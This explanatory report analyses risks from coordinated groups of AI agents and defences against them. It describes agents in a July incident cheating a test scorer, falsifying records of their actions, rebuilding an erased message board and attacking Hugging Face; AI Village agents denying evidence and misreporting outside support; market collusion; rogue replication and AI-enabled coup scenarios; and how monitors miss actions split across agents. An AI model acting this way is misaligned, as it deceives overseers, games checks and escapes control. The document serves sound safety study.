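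Suppose a monitor scores how suspicious each action is and raises an alarm when one agent's total reaches 10. An agent with 12 points triggers the alarm, but four agents with 3 points each do not. Adding the four agents' scores together would trigger it, but the monitor would first have to identify them as a group. Adding up the scores of a thousand unrelated agents would cause constant false alarms.

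A website or other service that agents contact has even less information, because it receives only their requests. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) simulated groups of up to 10,000 users of a public service. The members of some groups together gathered extensive information about the service while each stayed within normal limits. One detector caught every attack of the kinds it was trained on, with no false alarms, but only 3% of attacks of new kinds. Another, which accumulated weak evidence over time, caught 85.7% of attacks when there were 10,000 users, so a large group can be easier to notice than a small one. The simulated users followed fixed scripts, and a group of AI agents might be less predictable.

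Tavakkoli and colleagues also point out that if a group's requests look exactly like those of ordinary users, no detector that uses only the requests can do better than guessing. The service would need more information about who is asking, or would have to reveal less to everyone.

### Many failures from one cause

Agents can also fail together without interacting. In a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described what he called a correlated automation failure. A shock such as a war or a cyberattack might make some automated systems misbehave, which would worsen the shock and cause more systems to fail. People who relied on these systems for most things might not be able to recover.

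Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail each day, and more than 20 almost never do. Now suppose instead that the agents fail only from a shared cause, which has a 1% chance of occurring each day and makes every agent fail. The average is still 10 failures a day, but all 1,000 agents fail together on about one day in 100. A company prepared for 20 failures would be overwhelmed on that day, even though the same preparation is almost always enough when failures are independent.

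Testing is also less informative when failures share a cause. If failures are independent, a test of 500 agents has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the shared cause is absent during the test, the company could test all 1,000 agents and find none.

Most groups probably fall between these extremes, because agents with the same weights still have different tasks and histories. Some companies argue that their models are safe because the models do not pursue the same hidden goal across many situations. Anderson notes that this does not rule out context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations but could affect many instances at once. He considers such failures less dangerous than agents that deliberately plan together, but believes AI companies still underestimate them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discusses context-dependent misalignment,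 but he thinks it gives too little weight to very widespread failures.

A group can also be more reliable than its members if they make different errors. If three agents each give a wrong answer 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors as it goes. It discards any answer whose form suggests a mistake, especially a mistake that other agents are likely to repeat.

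### What it takes to stop a group

Ending every running instance may not stop a group permanently. If its credentials still work, a new instance can use them, and an agent that controls computing power can start more copies. People therefore also have to revoke the group's credentials and access to computing power, close the channels through which surviving agents could find one another, and delete the files, code and messages from which new agents could learn what earlier ones knew. Investigators need those records, so someone has to copy them to a place the agents cannot reach before deleting them.

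The last step is the hardest to complete, because knowledge can survive in unexpected places. The July agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI erased the first one, probably because of what the model had learned in training. Removing such knowledge may require retraining or retiring the model. To learn how behaviour spreads through surviving records, *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests studying another case that OpenAI documented, in which a single agent passed behaviour from one of its own contexts to the next.

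A group can outlast most of its members if new ones join quickly enough. Suppose a group of 1,000 agents gains 10% a day and loses 8%. It then grows by 2% a day:

Size after t days = 1,000 × 1.02ᵗ

The group doubles to 2,000 agents in about 35 days. If defenders remove agents at random, only about 54 of the original 1,000 remain by then, so nearly all the members are new. Whether it is still the same group depends on whether the new members have inherited its aim and methods.

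In this example, a group that lost 90% of its members at once would recover in about 116 days if the daily rates stayed the same. Raising daily removals from 8% to 12% would halve the group about every 34 days. Stopping all additions would halve it in just over 8 days, even with removals still at 8%. OpenAI could stop additions to the July group because it launched the batches of agents that new members came from. It could not stop additions to a group that found its own computers, as in METR's rogue replication model.

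### Defences for the whole group

The most direct defence is to isolate agents from one another. This doesn't require knowing what the agents want, but it can slow down agents that would otherwise share code and results. Isolation also has to cover everything the agents can change or read. OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, were separate but fetched software from a shared store.

Tomašev and colleagues propose verified identities for agent markets. These would also let people recognise agents that belong together and withdraw their access all at once. This fails if agents can use one another's accounts, as some did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Verified identities can also help a rogue group, since members that can check who sent a message have more reason to trust it. The July agents began signing their messages for this purpose.

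A monitor is less likely to fail in the same way as the agents it watches if it is a different model. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% of those actions get past both, but two copies of the same model might miss the same 10%. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different family of models. But he warns that using a monitor to penalise bad behaviour during training could teach agents to hide the behaviour from it or collude with it.

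Companies could test groups as well as individual agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 safety tests and argues that tests of single agents cannot predict risks such as collusion. Tests of single agents also have other problems. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of the tests, they found no evidence that the tests ranked the models in a consistent order.

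According to Anderson, the safety reports that companies publish with their models contained almost no tests of groups of agents as of August 2026, apart from Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of ability for Claude Opus 5. Testing every combination is hard because ten kinds of agent can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a small group may not behave like a large one, so companies would still have to monitor groups in use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* calls for monitoring groups as well as individual agents, and for coordinated incident reporting.

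### Rules with penalties

Another approach is to make harmful cooperation unprofitable. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this using a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two AI agents each ran a firm that could make two products. They could not talk, but they could see past prices, quantities and profits. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm making mostly one product and facing little competition for it.

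The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, agents tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion. In the third, a program watched the market for signs of collusion and imposed published penalties, starting with a warning. Repeated violations led to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits, and then to suspension from the market. Firms that returned to competing could earn credits to reduce their penalties.

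The logic of the penalties is that collusion stops paying when:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

If collusion earns a firm an extra $100 a round and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least $400 to offset the gain. The agents don't need to value the rule itself, as long as they respond to the penalty.

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each set of conditions, using both same-model and mixed pairs drawn from three models. They graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

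| | No rules | Written ban only | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect overall, though pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so mixing models did not prevent collusion here.

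The threat of a penalty was often not enough by itself. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also monitored some of the signs the researchers used to grade collusion, namely how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. Agents could therefore have improved their grades by avoiding those signs while limiting competition in some other way. Total profits were about 16% lower than in the market without rules, which suggests more competition, but some of that drop came from fines.

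Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to exploit fixed rules, and that a market with two firms leaves out much of real business. The program could also see every sale and punish every firm. If agents had escaped to computers outside human control, people could not see everything they did or punish all of them.

### Whether ordinary security is enough

Some of these defences may be unnecessary if people can switch the agents off. Large groups of the most capable agents need a great deal of computing power, and a few companies own most of it. Those companies can shut down machines without understanding the agents' goals or how they are organised. Before then, they can limit what agents can do through ordinary security, such as giving each agent access only to what it needs, replacing exposed passwords, and keeping machines off the internet. The July attack depended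 on failures in this kind of security, and it ended without any new technique for controlling groups.

But owning the computers helps only if the owner notices the group and wants to stop it. A group the size of the one that attacked Hugging Face would be about 2% of the agents that Anthropic runs at once on its most-used internal platform, and its members could look like agents doing ordinary work. Companies also use agents to write code and monitor other agents, so a rogue group might gain influence over the systems meant to catch it. As a company comes to rely on its agents, shutting them all down to remove a few becomes more expensive. A state or criminal organization that runs agents on its own computers does not want to stop them.

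Ordinary security is most likely to be enough against a group of agents inside a company that is actively looking for such groups and can tolerate interruptions to its work. It is least likely to be enough when the agents' operator is the attacker, because the victim then controls only its own systems and has to recognise the group from the requests it receives. Companies that can stop a group but check their agents one at a time fall between these cases. The easiest improvement for them is probably to compare the records they already keep, so that a monitor can notice when several agents are working on parts of the same harmful task.

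## How AI collectives differ from human organisations

The July agents had coordinators, rules and a division of labour, as companies do. However, economic theories of human organisations depend on facts about people, such as that they work for pay and can refuse an order. Only some of these facts hold for AI agents, so the theories may not correctly predict how groups of agents will behave.

### Firms made of copies

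*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a future economy in which companies scan human brains and run them as software. Employers would copy the most productive of these "ems", so most would descend from fewer than a thousand people. The copies of one person would form a clan, which would have a reason to police its members because any misconduct would damage its reputation. An em could create a short-lived copy, called a "spur", to do a small job and then end or retire. Because employers could always make more workers, competition would push wages down to about the cost of running an em.

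The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discusses AI-run companies in *What will automated firms look like?*, an animated film based on one of his essays. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he argues that people who expect human-level AI think too much about how clever one model will be and too little about the advantages of being digital. A company could copy its best AI worker thousands of times, with its judgement intact. It could also distil AI workers (train smaller, cheaper models to imitate them) and merge what different copies had learned. A successful firm could even copy itself whole, which human companies do badly because much of what makes them work is in their employees' heads.

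Hanson can draw on existing social science because ems are people, with human memories and fears. Language models learn from human writing but don't necessarily behave like the people who wrote it. Hanson's prediction about wages depends only on cheap copying, so it may apply to AI agents too. His prediction about clans also requires the copies to care about a shared reputation, and it is unclear whether current agents do.

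The firm Patel describes relies on abilities that agents mostly lack. For example, the July agents could not merge what they had learned, and they communicated in writing. Copies of the best engineer would also have that engineer's blind spots.

### Skills, memories and working hours

A company that spends years training an employee has one trained employee, who may leave. If a company spends 10 million dollars on specialised training for a model and runs 10,000 copies, the training costs 1,000 dollars per copy, and the copies cannot resign. OpenAI's launch of tens of thousands of agents in July shows how easily a developer can run many copies. But every copy needs its own computing power. A developer can also duplicate an instance along with everything in its context window, but if the two instances then work separately for a week, the developer cannot easily combine what they have learned.

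AI agents can leave notes for each other, as people do. When the founder of the July message board passed its file to its successor, the successor decided not to inspect one piece of code because it saw that the founder had already done so. Other discoveries spread less easily, even though the agents had nearly identical training. At least three agents found ways to falsify the record of their actions before another agent announced the method that others adopted. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the earlier methods may have gone unnoticed because their inventors had not posted easy-to-use code and instructions.

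The AI Village, an experiment in which agents share goals, a group chat and email, shows what happens to agents' memory over longer periods. It now has 27 agents, which run on several companies' models for eight hours a day. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports that this process preserves conclusions better than the doubts attached to them. An agent may keep a note that a problem "has been resolved" but lose any record of how it knew. As people in offices also do, the agents write guides for newcomers without telling them the guides exist, and rediscover lessons they have already written down.

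Agents can work without sleep. A week has 168 hours, so one agent can work about as many hours as four full-time employees. Most agents also read and write much faster than people, but they still have to wait for experiments to finish and for people to answer emails. Agents also don't always use the time they have. In the Village, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising to make progress and then stopped 80 minutes early, and the organisers eventually added automatic reminders for idle agents.

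Agents can also spend long hours on useless work. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which the political scientist Andy Hall asked agents to write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

### Pay, careers and being ended

An AI agent earns nothing and cannot be promoted, so it lacks one of the main reasons people behave well at work, which is to keep their jobs. Like an employee who plans to retire tomorrow, an agent whose run ends tonight has less to lose by cheating.

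The budget an agent can spend on a task is nevertheless something like an income. The July agents compared their remaining budgets when deciding who should take on a risky job. A few also made explicit trades. One offered to keep a background process running for another agent if that agent did the same for it. Wijk and colleagues found that such trades made up a very small part of the board's activity.

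Developers routinely end agents, whereas employers can rarely ask people to die. The July volunteers gave up their own runs to test the scorer, which suggests that agents may accept being ended more readily than people would. However, one volunteer still had a very large budget left and worried that ending its run would forfeit its chance of passing. The others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero", so it was weighing a loss to itself, although a small one.

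AI agents and people differ less than they seem to in their willingness to sacrifice themselves. Soldiers and rescue workers also risk their lives for others, and ending one run of a model is not much like a death if the same model is still running elsewhere. A group may also resist shutdown even if its members do not, as the Agent-4 collective does in *AI 2027*.

### Names, law and dissent

An employee has a body, a legal name and a contract, so it is usually clear who works for a company. On the July board, any agent that posted was a member, identified by whatever name it chose. The successor chose a name to distinguish itself from the founder, which had the same task, but anyone could post under any name. The signatures that agents introduced on 13 July proved only that two messages came from the same key, because nothing tied the key to a particular agent. Resets also returned some agents'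 memory to an earlier state but left their messages on the board, so an agent could come across its own work without remembering it.

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that it matters which group agents think they belong to. The word "swarm" suggests collective intelligence but also stupid or destructive behaviour, and a model that applies the word to itself may act accordingly. This is plausible for systems that learn from language, but the July records cannot show whether the label changed anything.

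Human organisations also have a legal identity. A company can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and its managers can go to prison. Prison and fines do not deter an AI agent, so courts have to look for a person or company behind it. Companies cannot be imprisoned either, and the law influences them by penalising owners and managers for what the company does. This method works for an AI agent if it has an identifiable owner. If a harmful group includes agents from fifty companies, each owner can blame the others, and a population of escaped agents may have no owner to sue.

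Organisations also depend on members who object. Employees differ in conscience, have friends outside work, and can call a journalist or a regulator. If one copy of a model goes along with a crime, other copies may too. None of the July agents alerted a person, but one stayed out of the attack, so even near-identical agents did not all behave alike. Human employees often keep quiet too, and armies train recruits to respond alike.

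Dissent is in one respect easier to find among AI agents than among employees. If an agent writes in its reasoning that something is wrong, a monitor can read the objection even if the agent never raises it, whereas an employee's private doubts leave no record. Some of the July agents thought they had no way to report what they saw. Companies could give agents a way to report problems, but someone would have to read the reports.

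### Where a firm of agents would end

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that many people work under a manager, even though markets can allocate work, because markets are costly to use. A buyer has to find a seller and agree on a price for every job. Managers avoid these costs by giving orders, but this becomes more expensive as a firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

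Patel uses this theory to predict that AI firms will be much larger than today's companies, because copies can communicate so cheaply. But AI also makes markets cheaper to use. Suppose a task costs 10 dollars to organise inside a firm and 12 dollars to buy. If AI lowers these costs to 2 dollars and 1 dollar, the firm should start buying the task, even though organising it internally now costs a fifth as much. Patel also accepts that one firm would probably not absorb the whole economy, because firms need profits and losses to learn whether their plans work.

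Coase's central premise therefore still holds, but it does not predict whether AI firms will be large or small. Their size matters for threat models because a single firm can have one aim, whereas a network of trading agents, like the "patchwork" of Tomašev and colleagues, may have none. Members of the July group traded very little. They gave away information and assigned one another work, so the group resembled a firm more than a market, although nobody had hired them.

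Coase assumed that workers agree to follow orders, within limits, in exchange for pay. An AI agent makes no such agreement, and its limits come from its training and the permissions its operator gives it.

### Managers and the managed

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone relies on another person who has different interests and knows more about the work. Shareholders, for example, cannot easily tell whether a manager is serving their interests or pursuing a bigger office. The usual remedies are to inspect the work and to tie pay to results.

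The first premise, that interests differ, still holds, but for a different reason. People want money and leisure, while agents acquire their aims in training, and in July these aims included passing a test by cheating. The second premise, that the agent knows things the principal cannot see, holds less well. An employer can read a model's written reasoning and repeatedly put fresh copies in the same situation, which is impossible with a person. If a copy would steal in 1% of cases, 300 independent trials would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one theft. The test fails if the agent recognises it, and it reveals little about situations nobody thought to test.

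Rewarding a model for good results during training changes how it behaves later, much as tying pay to results changes how employees behave. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the easily measured parts of a job can draw effort away from the rest. A developer that rewards solved tasks but cannot measure honesty as reliably risks drawing a model's effort away from honesty in the same way.

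Orchestrators also have to rely on their subagents, but if all the agents want the same outcome in the world, the principal-agent problem almost disappears, because no agent gains by misleading another. This makes the group more efficient but harder for people to check. Prosecutors often break up criminal groups by offering one member a better deal, which does not work if the members want nothing for themselves.

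A manager can supervise only so many people, a limit known as the span of control. In 1933, the consultant V. A. Graicunas counted every relationship a manager might have to follow, including those among subordinates and with each possible group of them. For n subordinates, his formula is:

Relationships = n × (2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

The formula gives 100 relationships for five subordinates and 5,210 for ten. Managers ignore most of these, so the formula exaggerates their burden, but it shows why adding one subordinate can increase that burden disproportionately. The number of subordinates per manager also determines how many layers an organisation needs. A million workers need six layers below the top if each manager directs ten others, but only three if each directs a hundred.

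The limit comes from one manager's attention, so a company can ease it by copying an AI manager. But the copies have to keep their decisions consistent, which offsets some of the gain. The evidence from July is modest. Even the main coordinator sent out only a small share of the board's assignments, and it complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

### Free riders

If coordinators assigned so few tasks, it is surprising that so many agents worked for the group. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to pursue their common interests. Each member benefits from the group's success whether or not they helped, so each prefers to leave the work to others. Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion or private rewards for contributors, such as the insurance that some unions offer only to members.

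A general way to fool the scorer would have been this kind of shared benefit. A purely self-interested agent should contribute only if:

d × v > c

Here d is how much an agent's help raises the group's chance of success, v is what success is worth to the agent, and c is what the agent gives up by helping. If d is 0.01%, v is 100 and c is 1, the agent expects to gain 0.01 from helping but gives up 1, so it should not help.

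The calculation changes if the agent gives each of the other agents a tenth of the weight it gives itself. In a group of 1,200, success is worth about 121 times as much to it, and the benefit of helping is 1.21, which exceeds the cost. In a group of 100, the benefit is only 0.11. If d stays the same, such an agent therefore has more reason to help in a larger group, which is the opposite of Olson's prediction.

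Wijk and colleagues did not notice any of the July agents free riding, either by working only on their own tasks while encouraging others to do the generally useful work, or by persuading others to work on their tasks. Agents did prefer work that also helped with their own tasks, however, and a small fraction worked only on those tasks. In *AI for the Common Good?*, the historian Olcott (2026) suggests that the incident may hold a lesson about solidarity.

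The finding counts against Olson's theory less than it seems to. Many of the agents faced tasks they could not solve or believed they had already failed, so c was close to zero. Agents that posted also got a private reward, since they could expect answers to their own questions. Recruiters pressed some agents to volunteer, which is a mild form of compulsion. The agent that withdrew from its own experiment on the scorer made almost exactly Olson's calculation, weighing a benefit of less than 5% against a risk of perhaps more than 20%.

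The data could also leave out free riders. Wijk and colleagues studied agents that took part in the board, so an agent that read and used a post but never wrote anything would probably be missing. They also say only that they did not notice free riding, which is weaker evidence than searching for it and finding none.

Some agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, which Olson's self-interested member would not do. This could be because OpenAI trained them to collaborate or because they tend to follow instructions from the board. A pointless sacrifice would distinguish the two explanations, since an agent that cares about the group should refuse it and one that merely follows instructions should make it. Nobody has run that test on the July model.

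### Tribes and swarms

Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, attributes the agents' cooperation to culture rather than calculation. He argues that they behaved like a tribe, whose members pass on common knowledge, and not like a swarm. Members of a swarm respond to their neighbours, as birds do in a flock, without a leader or shared script.

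According to Morris, human tribes depend on three instincts. People imitate their peers, which produces norms. They emulate members with prestige, which produces shared ideals and a willingness to make sacrifices. They preserve past practices, which produces institutions that outlast any member. He finds all three instincts in the July records, citing the agents' rules for holding and vetoing actions, their risky experiments, and the signatures that proved who sent a message. He thinks the agents went through the same steps as our ancestors, but in days.

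The records support the first step best, since agents visibly copied one another's mailboxes. The third step has some support. Wijk and colleagues report that later agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing, although they did not study this period. The evidence for prestige is weaker. Many agents accepted assignments from coordinators, but the records do not show that these agents admired the coordinators or tried to be like them.

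Morris's account also makes some events sound more tribal than they were. He says agents introduced signatures after impostors began faking messages, but they did so because one agent had posted under another's name by mistake. He compares the agents' changes to their records with the way communities tell flattering stories about their past, but the agents mainly wanted to fool the scorer. Unlike early humans, the agents did not have to invent vetoes or signatures, because they had learned about both from human writing.

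Other commentators reject this kind of language. Patel has described the OpenAI agents as three successive "AI civilisations", which Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, criticises as anthropomorphic. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, calls the real explanation of the swarms "relatively mundane". The essayist Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute between people who see the beginnings of a machine civilisation and security sceptics who see exposed credentials and badly isolated software. Both descriptions can be accurate, because poor isolation explains how the agents could meet but explains little of what they did next.

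Morris points out that swarms have no leader to remove, but that a few compromised members can mislead the rest. A tribe that checks who sent each message should be harder to mislead. The July group had barely started doing this, since fewer than 1% of its messages were signed.

### Trust that agents have to build

People who work for large organisations rarely have to decide from scratch whom to believe. Auditors check the accounts, courts enforce contracts, and professional bodies expel members who cheat. These institutions took centuries to develop, and they let strangers cooperate without knowing much about each other. A group of AI agents that hides from people cannot openly use these institutions.

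In the AI Village, agents without such support badly misjudged whom to trust. In one game, agents secretly rolled a virtual die each day, and any agent that rolled a one had to hide a reference to an egg in the group's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the logs, but Sonnet was so confident that others began to doubt the evidence, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised. On another occasion, a DeepSeek model mistook untidy spacing in GPT-5's code for a secret message, and the group voted GPT-5 out.

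Agreement among agents can also make an error harder to correct. The Village agents once imagined a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it did not exist, they thought they were being deceived, and a history of the Village later praised them for trusting their "collective experience". During a project on poverty, the charity Heifer International politely rejected them, and they recorded the rejection as support for their work. By the end, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using their software for more than 100 million people.

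Human groups also talk themselves into false beliefs, but they usually contain people with different training and different reasons to object. Uniform groups have much less of that protection, and conformity experiments suggest that discussion does not make up for this. The Village ran on several companies' models and still made these mistakes, so mixing models is not enough to prevent them.

Kozobarich expects better models to fix some of these faults, but not the ones that come from how agents work together. A group could also borrow human institutions instead of building its own. Agents that work openly for a company can rely on its contracts and bank, and a criminal operator can supply money and settle disputes. This consideration therefore counts most against groups without human backers.

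### How many people a coup needs

Rulers and plotters have always depended on other people. Seizing power illegally takes soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

Large plots are also hard to keep secret. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of informing the authorities, a plot of 10 people stays secret about 90% of the time. With 100 people the figure is 37%, and with 1,000 it is 0.004%. If AI systems can replace 990 of the 1,000, the plot becomes much safer for its leaders.

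In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. People who run an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, pass every inspection and later act on their behalf. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and develop weapons until nobody could resist. Davidson discusses the argument with Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

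In all three cases, the AI systems do what some person wants, so making them more obedient does not help. Their uniformity also helps a plotter. Any of 1,000 human soldiers might refuse an order out of conscience, but with 1,000 copies of a model, the plotter may need to test only one, because if it obeys, the rest probably will.

The same uniformity could protect people. If developers train a model to refuse unlawful orders and the training works, every copy will refuse them, whereas no army can guarantee that all its soldiers will. This protection depends on who controls the training and whether outsiders can check it, so Davidson and colleagues want independent audits for secret loyalties and clear rules about which orders an AI system may follow.

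The argument also depends on how far governments automate. An AI model cannot occupy a television station without robots or people, and in a country that keeps human soldiers and officials, they can still refuse to take part in a coup. Voters, courts and foreign governments can resist too, especially if they have capable AI systems of their own. A plotter who relies on AI systems also risks losing power to them if they have aims of their own, because the plotter may have removed everyone who could have stopped them.

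Automation could weaken the check that human staff place on a coup before anyone plans one. A government might replace clerks, analysts and drone pilots one department at a time to save money, without anyone intending to weaken that check. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A plotter would then have to corrupt several models instead of one, although models with similar training may comply with the same order.

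## How analysts study collectives that do not yet exist

Analysts of coordinated AI agents have to reason from stories, calculations, games, experiments and the few incidents on record, because most of the situations they study have not happened. No government has automated enough of its army and civil service to show whether a handful of people could use AI systems to seize power, and no police force has had to hunt down a million escaped agents. The methods support different kinds of claim. A story can explain how a catastrophe might unfold, but it is not evidence that one is likely. Investigating an incident can establish what one group did, though not how often others would do the same.

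### Written scenarios

A scenario has to include details that a general argument can skip, such as who pays for the agents' computers. It also lets a critic change one assumption and follow the consequences. For example, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant of *AI 2027* posted on the forum LessWrong, departs from the original story in mid-2026. It supposes that a developer then publishes the weights of a model that can copy itself onto rented computers and keep running without human oversight.

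In the story, some people release the model carelessly, while others release it deliberately with money and instructions to multiply. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 rogue instances, but that total is a poor guide to the size of any hostile collective because their goals differ. About 70% aim only to earn money, often for whoever launched them, and 20% use state resources to wage cyberwarfare. Another 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3%, or about 3,000 instances, have destructive ones.

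According to the variant, the original scenario ends in a world dominated by the United States, whereas the variant ends with two politically balanced "half-worlds" that expand into the solar system together under a treaty. One reason for the difference is that the leading company, OpenBrain, loses its lead. After China steals its Agent-2 model, the US government lets Agent-2 carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and some instances rent computers from cloud providers. One provider realises what it is hosting, copies the weights and sells access to them. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can run Agent-2. Other companies come within two months of OpenBrain, which now has little reason to keep the model to itself and releases it. The other reason is that constant crises give governments a lasting motive to cooperate, and the threat from Agent-4 brings the superpowers together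 earlier.

OpenBrain's loss of its lead follows fairly directly from the leak, but the cooperation does not. States in the story like cyberwarfare agents partly because the agents' origin can be hidden. A government that cannot tell a foreign attack from a stray agent might trust its rivals less, so the same open release could lead to a war. Readers questioned other assumptions. One expected rogue agents to concentrate on winning human followers. Another suggested that OpenBrain would have Agent-2 examine the published model and, if it proved dangerous, lobby for laws against open models, which might end the story early.

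A scenario that gives dates can be partly tested against events. The variant has about 100,000 rogue instances in November 2026 and about a million by April 2027, though its author thinks Agent-2 is too large for the number to exceed a few million. As far as is publicly known, no self-funding population of agents close to 100,000 existed in November 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that July ran on OpenAI's own computers. A missed date doesn't refute the mechanism, but readers have less reason to rely on a scenario if its predicted events repeatedly fail to happen on time.

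Scenarios can also help analysts discover risks without predicting anything. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov imagine agents trading in an electricity grid and agents working in a welfare system. In the grid, the researchers look for herding, tacit collusion, chaotic prices and agents that invent their own ways of communicating. In the welfare system, they describe implicit social scoring, in which the agents' interactions end up rating citizens. Two hand-picked settings cannot show how common these patterns are, but a grid operator could check its own system for the ones in the grid scenario.

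### Stepwise estimates

Another approach breaks a catastrophe into steps. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces how a hazard leads to an event and then to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin calls this "risk pathway modeling" because it maps routes to harm without quantifying the risk. Chin distinguishes risk modeling from "threat modeling", which implies an attacker, because some risks have none. The pathways show where a safeguard could interrupt events.

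Analysts can easily make mistakes when they assign probabilities to the steps in a threat model. Suppose a collective can cause a catastrophe only if its members acquire a harmful aim, find one another, escape notice, secure computing power that nobody can switch off, and overcome their target's defences. An analyst who gives each step a 50% chance and treats the steps as independent gets 0.5⁵, or about 3%, but other assumptions give very different estimates.

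| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent steps | 0.5⁵ | 3% |
| A shared cause makes every step 80% likely in half of possible worlds and 20% likely in the rest | (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ÷ 2 | 16% |
| Two independent routes through each step | (1 − 0.5²)⁵ | 24% |
| Twenty independent attempts | 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰ | 47% |
| Two more necessary steps that the analyst forgot | 0.5⁷ | 0.8% |

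The steps in a threat model may share a cause, such as a race between companies that makes all of them careless. Even if each step has a 50% chance on average, the steps then tend to succeed or fail together. To allow for this, the analyst should estimate how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened. If agents have already found one another inside a company, its monitoring is probably poor, so they are also more likely to escape notice.

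Alternative routes matter because agents that cannot rent computers might steal them. Repeated attempts matter because a developer may run thousands of groups, but these attempts all take place in the same world, so their outcomes are not independent. With the shared cause in the table, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 20 attempts and only about 52% after 100, compared with 96% for 100 independent attempts. The chance barely rises because one of the first few attempts will probably succeed in the careless world, while hardly any ever will in the careful world. Knowing which world we are in is therefore more useful than counting attempts. Defenders can also learn from a failed attempt, which makes the next one harder.

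Including steps that were left out would lower the estimated probability. For example, the agents might also have to keep cooperating after their first success and stop people from regaining control. However, the number of steps is partly the analyst's choice. Replacing one step that has a 50% chance with two steps that each have a 50% chance halves the final estimate, even though the actual risk hasn't changed.

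The total is therefore less useful than the comparison between steps. An analyst who concludes from the July attack that agents will almost certainly find one another would raise the 3% to 6%, while one who already expected this has no reason to change their estimate. A chain of steps also suits linear threats better than what Chin calls non-linear ones, in which small failures feed back on one another until a whole system breaks down. Critch's production web is non-linear because each firm's automation increases the pressure on the others to automate.

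### Games and the shared environment

Game theory gives firmer conclusions, but about simpler worlds. The analyst specifies the players, their choices and their payoffs, then proves what follows. One counterexample can refute a general claim, as when Agrawal and colleagues proved that a group of individually corrigible agents need not be corrigible. Such proofs cannot show that real agents have the payoffs the model assumes or reason as it assumes.

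Bariach and Law (2026) open *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, with a game-like scenario. A hundred fishing boats hear a warning that whales are nearby. Ninety turn back, while ten keep going and return with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. They argue that AI agents will soon work in settings without a supervising authority, fines or reputations, where well-behaved agents may lose out to agents that ignore the rules.

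We can add numbers to the story. Suppose captains copy whoever earned more, so that the ratio of boats that ignore warnings to boats that heed them doubles each season:

Ratio after t seasons = (1 ÷ 9) × 2ᵗ

After four seasons, 16 boats ignore warnings for every 9 that heed them, or 64% of the fleet. If fines had instead halved this ratio each season from the start, fewer than 1% would ignore warnings. The captains start out the same in both cases, and only the harbour's rules differ. The rate of copying is invented, but customers who switch to whichever AI agent gets the best results could have a similar effect.

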